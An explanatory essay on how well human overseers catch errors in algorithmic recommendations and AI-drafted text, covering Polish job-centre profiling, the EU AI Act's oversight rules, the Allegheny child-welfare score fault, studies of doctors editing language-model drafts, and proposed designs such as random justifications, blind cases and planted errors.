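An adviser interviewed the jobseeker and entered the answers to 24 questions, and a computer calculated the category. The adviser could change it, and the government described the system as an aid to the adviser's decision. In a 2015 report, the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, published official figures showing that advisers changed the category in 0.58 per cent of cases. The group said this was because advisers had little time, feared trouble with their superiors and believed that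 the computer was objective. Jobseekers had no right to appeal against their category.

The low rate doesn't prove that advisers were too deferential, because nobody had measured how often the category was wrong. But the arithmetic is discouraging. If it was wrong for one person in ten, advisers corrected at most 6 per cent of the errors, even if every change they made was right. It would have to have been wrong for fewer than one person in eighty for them to have corrected half. (Research on child-welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes closer to measuring what staff catch.)

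Advisers may have used more discretion than the figure suggests, though, because they typed in the answers. An adviser who thought a client belonged in a different category could have recorded an ambiguous reply in a way that put the client there. The log would then show that she accepted the recommendation. The merchants who changed a demand forecast before an algorithm set the stock levels did something similar, but their company let them do it openly and could measure the results.

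The contrast with Kentucky fits Albright's account of blame. A judge who waives bail risks bad press, so she has a motive to overrule a lenient default. A job-centre adviser risks nothing by leaving the computer's category unchanged, and the person harmed by it has no way to complain. But the two groups also differ in status, training and workload, and any of these might matter more.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government should have set out in a statute, not a ministerial regulation, which personal data the profiling could use. The ruling led the government to abolish profiling in 2019. It was not based on how often advisers overrode the system.

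### What European law asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act deals with this kind of passivity in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" systems. These include many that public agencies use to decide who gets essential benefits and services, as well as systems for hiring, policing and the courts. The article requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

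- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

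Under the original Act, these duties would have begun on 2 August 2026 for the uses it lists, such as hiring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. On that timetable, Article 14 does not yet apply in late 2026.

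Article 14 doesn't regulate the designer's three choices: what happens if the overseer does nothing, whether she must give a reason for disagreeing, and whether she should judge the case before seeing the output. Poland's advisers had the power to override that the article demands, and they used it in one case in 170. The article also requires that overseers be made aware of over-reliance, but it has no such requirement for under-reliance, which was the more common failing among the judges Angelova and colleagues studied. Some of the simplest tools may fall outside the Act, because its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. That might well exclude a questionnaire like Poland's, whose points officials fixed in advance.

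## Studies of what people catch when the algorithm is wrong

The Polish figures do not show how many wrong categories the advisers missed. To measure this, researchers need recommendations they know to be wrong, either because somebody planted the errors or because the software broke.

### A faulty risk score at a child-welfare hotline

The software that scores calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, broke. When somebody phones the hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016 the worker has seen a risk score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will later place a child outside the home, another predicts whether there will be a further report, and the screen shows the highest score for any child in the case. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen marks the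 investigation as "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. The worker does not need approval to investigate a low-scoring family.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about families, including parts of their child-welfare history. This caused mostly small errors in the scores, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

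| Cases up to December 2017 | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases flagged as mandatory | 66% |
| Cases wrongly flagged as mandatory | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Workers were good at catching scores that were too low. Among families with a middling displayed score, they investigated about twice as often when the correct score was higher than the one displayed. They seem to have been right, since more than half of those investigations led the county to open a case and offer services, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Families who should have had the mandatory flag were about as likely to be investigated whether or not the fault had removed it, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low.

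There is much weaker evidence that workers resisted scores that were too high. They investigated 57 per cent of wrongly flagged cases, only nine points below the rate for all flagged cases. In a second analysis with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted 41 wrongly flagged cases. With so few cases, a rate of 57 per cent could be off by about 15 points either way.

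The second analysis also compared these cases with similar ones that had a correct score and no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for the wrongly flagged cases, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance, but together they suggest that workers followed some of the wrong flags.

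So workers caught the errors they could correct freely and may have struggled with those they needed permission to correct, as one would expect if the supervisor rule deterred some helpful overrides. But missing a child in danger is worse than making a needless visit, so even without the rule, workers had good reason to be more sceptical of a low score than of a high one.

The fault was also not random, which makes all these comparisons less certain. A query that wrongly returns zero can only hide something that exists, so it probably lowered the scores of families with long records. Their risk may have been obvious from the phone call. Workers only had to base their decision on something besides the score, without necessarily noticing that the software was broken. That is still independent scrutiny, but it is weak evidence that they would have caught a subtler fault.

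De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why hotline workers kept scrutinizing the tool's output. Workers heard the allegation and could open the county's database, which still held the correct facts. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records. The tool also displayed only a number. Listing the facts behind it might have exposed the zeros, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the database. The researchers couldn't vary any of these conditions, and they wonder whether people hired after the tool's launch would do as well.

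A randomised trial in another American county supports the idea that separate information matters. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of about five social workers who met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could look up a score based on past records, and did so in at least 73 per cent of decisions. They could disagree with the score without permission. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21 per cent among children in those families, although the teams investigated no more families overall and no more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that they spent more of their discussion on what the score left out, such as recent changes at home.

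Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had made investigations mandatory above some score. They conclude that the teams' own choices were probably better. The trial did not test such a rule, but the estimate is a reason to doubt that the county needed to make it harder for the teams to override the algorithm.

### Adjusting advice without knowing anything more

People are much worse at finding errors when they have only the information the algorithm uses. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mainly students, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Each of the 20 profiles listed nine facts about a pupil. Participants chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the estimates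 unchanged. The other group saw the estimates already filled in and could change them.

Participants chose the model 73 per cent of the time when they could adjust its estimates, compared with 66 per cent when they couldn't. They also felt more confident in the predictions they submitted. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

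Participants changed 63 per cent of the pre-filled estimates, so pre-filling the answer did not make them passive. But they did not focus their changes on the worst estimates. They adjusted 60 per cent of the estimates in the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64 per cent of the rest. When they adjusted one of the worst, they also moved it less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the others.

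Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed as an emergency brake. That is true of their experiment, but the participants had almost no way to spot the model's large errors. The model had already used all nine facts, so a very large error usually meant that the pupil was unusual in a way the profile didn't show. Participants also never learned the correct answers, so they couldn't find out which of their changes had helped. A call worker in Allegheny, by contrast, could also get information from the caller.

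The extra uptake had no benefit here because the human estimates were just as accurate as the model's. It would help if people who rejected an algorithm fell back on a less accurate method. If the right to adjust still raised uptake from 66 to 73 per cent, and the average error among people using the model from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, it would reduce the overall error if the fallback method had an average error of more than about 24 percentiles.

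### Drafts that doctors edit

Many hospitals are trying out language models that draft replies to patients' messages. The draft is the default, because any sentence the doctor doesn't change goes to the patient. Unlike the students in Zurich, doctors have information that the software lacks, so they should be able to catch its mistakes.

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote a reply from scratch, another edited an AI's draft, and a third told the AI what to change. Some of the AI's drafts contained errors, none of them planted. One draft wrongly assured patients that the surgeon would not put a needle in the eye, and another told them to fast for six hours when two hours is enough.

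The surgeons who could edit directly left 110 of the 144 drafts (76 per cent) exactly as they were. Judging by the published averages, they spent roughly 21 seconds on each draft they left alone, which is about enough time to read it. But they corrected only what they thought was clearly wrong. One surgeon normally told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he let a draft say one week because it was "not completely wrong". Another said that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

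Yet the edited drafts were safer than the replies the surgeons wrote themselves. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each reply was written, rated 7 of the 144 edited replies (about 5 per cent) as harmful, compared with 14 of those written from scratch. Those 7 would still have reached patients. The surgeons' own replies were short, averaging 90 characters against 335, and may have left out necessary warnings. A high share of untouched drafts is therefore a poor measure of how much scrutiny was lost.

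Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) planted errors in draft radiology reports for a small study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*. Three readers wrote reports on 20 chest scans, starting either from a draft or from the usual template, which describes a normal chest. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors, such as reporting a finding that wasn't there or omitting a real one.

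The finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors when readers started from a draft and 0.38 when they started from the template, a difference well within chance. The 30 reports based on drafts therefore contained about eight such errors, while the drafts themselves must have started with at least 15 or so planted errors. The readers probably removed many of these, although some planted errors may have been too minor to count. Drafts also reduced the typical time per report by 24 per cent. With three readers, the study could easily have missed a real increase in errors. Several of the researchers worked for a company that develops radiology AI.

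*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,570 real patient messages to Stanford clinicians, who were free to ignore the AI draft and write their own reply. They used only 132 of the drafts, or 8 per cent. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and had to edit nearly all of those before sending. The Indian surgeons could not set a draft aside and start from scratch, which may be one reason they accepted so many.

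An AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in the drafts that the Stanford clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. The clinicians avoided drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name or an incomplete answer. A few subtler errors, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care, were more common in the drafts they used, but only by about one percentage point or less, which amounts to one or two messages.

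The checker may also have missed errors of this kind. In a sample of 100 drafts, a physician found faults in clinical reasoning in 54, and the checker found them in 36. It is also unclear how many errors reached patients, because Chen and colleagues counted errors in the drafts, and clinicians may have corrected some before replying.

Omissions are a plausible weak point in any draft. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, points out that a reader can correct a wrong sentence by looking at it but has to think of a missing one unprompted. Acosta's screen highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not, so it would have drawn readers' attention to an invented finding but not to one the draft left out.

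### Asking for reasons to agree

Asking for a reason for every agreement would restore the incentive to check, but it takes a lot of writing. A cheaper remedy is to ask only after a random sample of agreements. In the checking model, the planner stopped looking for errors when an override cost her 60, because the return on checking fell to 4 and the effort was 5. Suppose that she now has to justify a share *s* of the orders she leaves alone, at the same cost of 60 each. She checks again if

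0.1 × (100 − 60 + 60*s*) > 5,

which is true if *s* is more than one in six. With four hundred products, that means up to 67 explanations a week instead of four hundred. The system must not reveal which orders are in the sample until she has decided, or she will check only those.

In the trials of required reasons in forecasting, antibiotic prescribing and palliative care, only people who departed from the recommendation had to give a reason, so the trials don't test this design. The closest practical example is Grimon and Mills's county, where the team wrote notes on every family whatever it decided, so agreeing with the score saved no paperwork. But the teams wrote notes with or without the score, so the trial can't show what the notes contributed. The notes also took up the time of five people, and a wholesaler would be unlikely to commit that much staff time to a lemonade order.

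### Friction only where the algorithm is confident

Another proposal is to make disagreement harder only when the algorithm is very likely to be right. If it is right 95 per cent of the time when confident and 55 per cent of the time when unsure, a random override would correct an error in 5 per cent of the confident cases and 45 per cent of the others. Making overrides harder only in the confident cases should therefore deter mostly harmful ones, and leave people free to use their judgement where it is most useful.

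The closest test described so far is Holstein and colleagues' experiment with distorted photographs, in which a targeted bonus worked better than a uniform one. But the experiment rewarded effort on the uncertain cases and did not make it harder to disagree on the confident ones, so it supports targeting more than friction. The study of veterinary radiologists proposed this kind of friction but did not test it.

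Allegheny's rule is a rough version of the same idea, since it added a hurdle only at the top of the scale. A high risk score is not quite the same as a confident one, because a prediction of very low risk can be just as certain. The wrong flags there show the main danger, which is that software that has lost half its data can still produce an extreme score, and the hurdle then makes the error harder to correct.

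People may also defer to extreme advice when nothing makes it harder to override. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. Sele and Chugunova's participants were less likely to change very high or very low estimates. An organisation that makes extreme advice harder to override should therefore keep checking how often the algorithm's high-confidence recommendations are right. To do this, it needs a source of correct answers other than its users' agreement.

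### Blind cases and planted errors

Some of those answers could come from cases that people judge without seeing the recommendation. In Catalonia, staff who assess prisoners' risk of reoffending use a system called RisCanvi, which shows its assessment first, with buttons to validate or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with the system 96.8 per cent of the time. Because they don't record a judgement of their own, it's impossible to tell from that figure how often they reached the same conclusion and how often they accepted the assessment without judging the case themselves.

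Blind judgements on a random share of cases would separate the two. If the planner decided twenty of her four hundred weekly orders without seeing the forecast, she would make about a thousand blind decisions a year. If the forecast is badly wrong one time in ten, about a hundred of those decisions would show whether she avoids the error on her own, which is enough to estimate her success rate to within about ten percentage points. The company could then compare that rate with her success rate when she sees a wrong forecast. But if the forecast is wrong only once in a hundred times, she would make only about ten such decisions a year, which is far too few.

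The same data would show whether she and the software tend to be wrong about the same things. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes this kind of audit for hospitals, argues that a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. People lose the software's help when they make the blind decisions, but the system could restore most of the benefit by revealing the recommendation afterwards and letting them revise.

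It is less clear that a few blind cases would make people more alert in the rest. In the experiments on judgement-first order, participants judged every case before seeing the advice, and the benefits were modest. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then again with a language model's answer, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When the model's advice was wrong, they resisted it 92 per cent of the time if it had no supporting citation, but only 35 per cent if it had one. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers with citations may also have been more convincing in other ways. Even so, answering first evidently did little to protect the physicians from wrong answers that came with a citation.

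Planting errors measures what people catch and also gives them a reason to stay alert. In the checking model, a forecast that is wrong only once in a hundred times isn't worth checking, even if disagreeing carries no penalty or extra work. If the company secretly falsified another 4 per cent of its forecasts, about one in twenty would be wrong, and checking would be just about worth the effort. That would take sixteen false forecasts a week, and it works only if the person checking earns as much for catching one as for catching a real error.

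If the planner missed a planted error, the company would also have to withdraw it before it took effect. With a timed default, that means before the order goes out at noon. In a hospital, failing to withdraw one could injure someone. People tend to trust an algorithm less after seeing it err, so the planner might start rejecting good forecasts too, unless she learned right afterwards which errors were planted.

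Acosta and colleagues planted errors in radiology drafts to measure how well reviewers caught them. Dratsch and colleagues did the same with mammograms, and the wrong suggestions misled even experienced readers. Neither study compared people who expected planted errors with people who didn't, so neither shows that planting errors keeps reviewers alert. The catch rate also depends on which errors are planted. The Stanford clinicians avoided drafts with the wrong name, so planting wrong names would produce a high catch rate without measuring whether clinicians notice missing advice.

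### Reading the reasons

Reviewing people's reasons for overriding recommendations has the best practical record of these designs. The Boston hospitals that read doctors' comments on alerts found and repaired dozens of broken rules, though the work needed a small permanent team. Nobody tested the practice in a randomised trial, but reviewers don't need a control group to recognise and fix a rule that fires on the wrong patients.

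The review doesn't by itself make anyone examine a recommendation more closely, and it can't reveal an error that everybody accepted. But it might have helped in Allegheny, where workers were investigating families whose scores were far too low. If they had recorded their reasons for investigating, and somebody had read "three earlier reports on file" beside a score calculated from zero earlier reports, the county might have found the fault much sooner.
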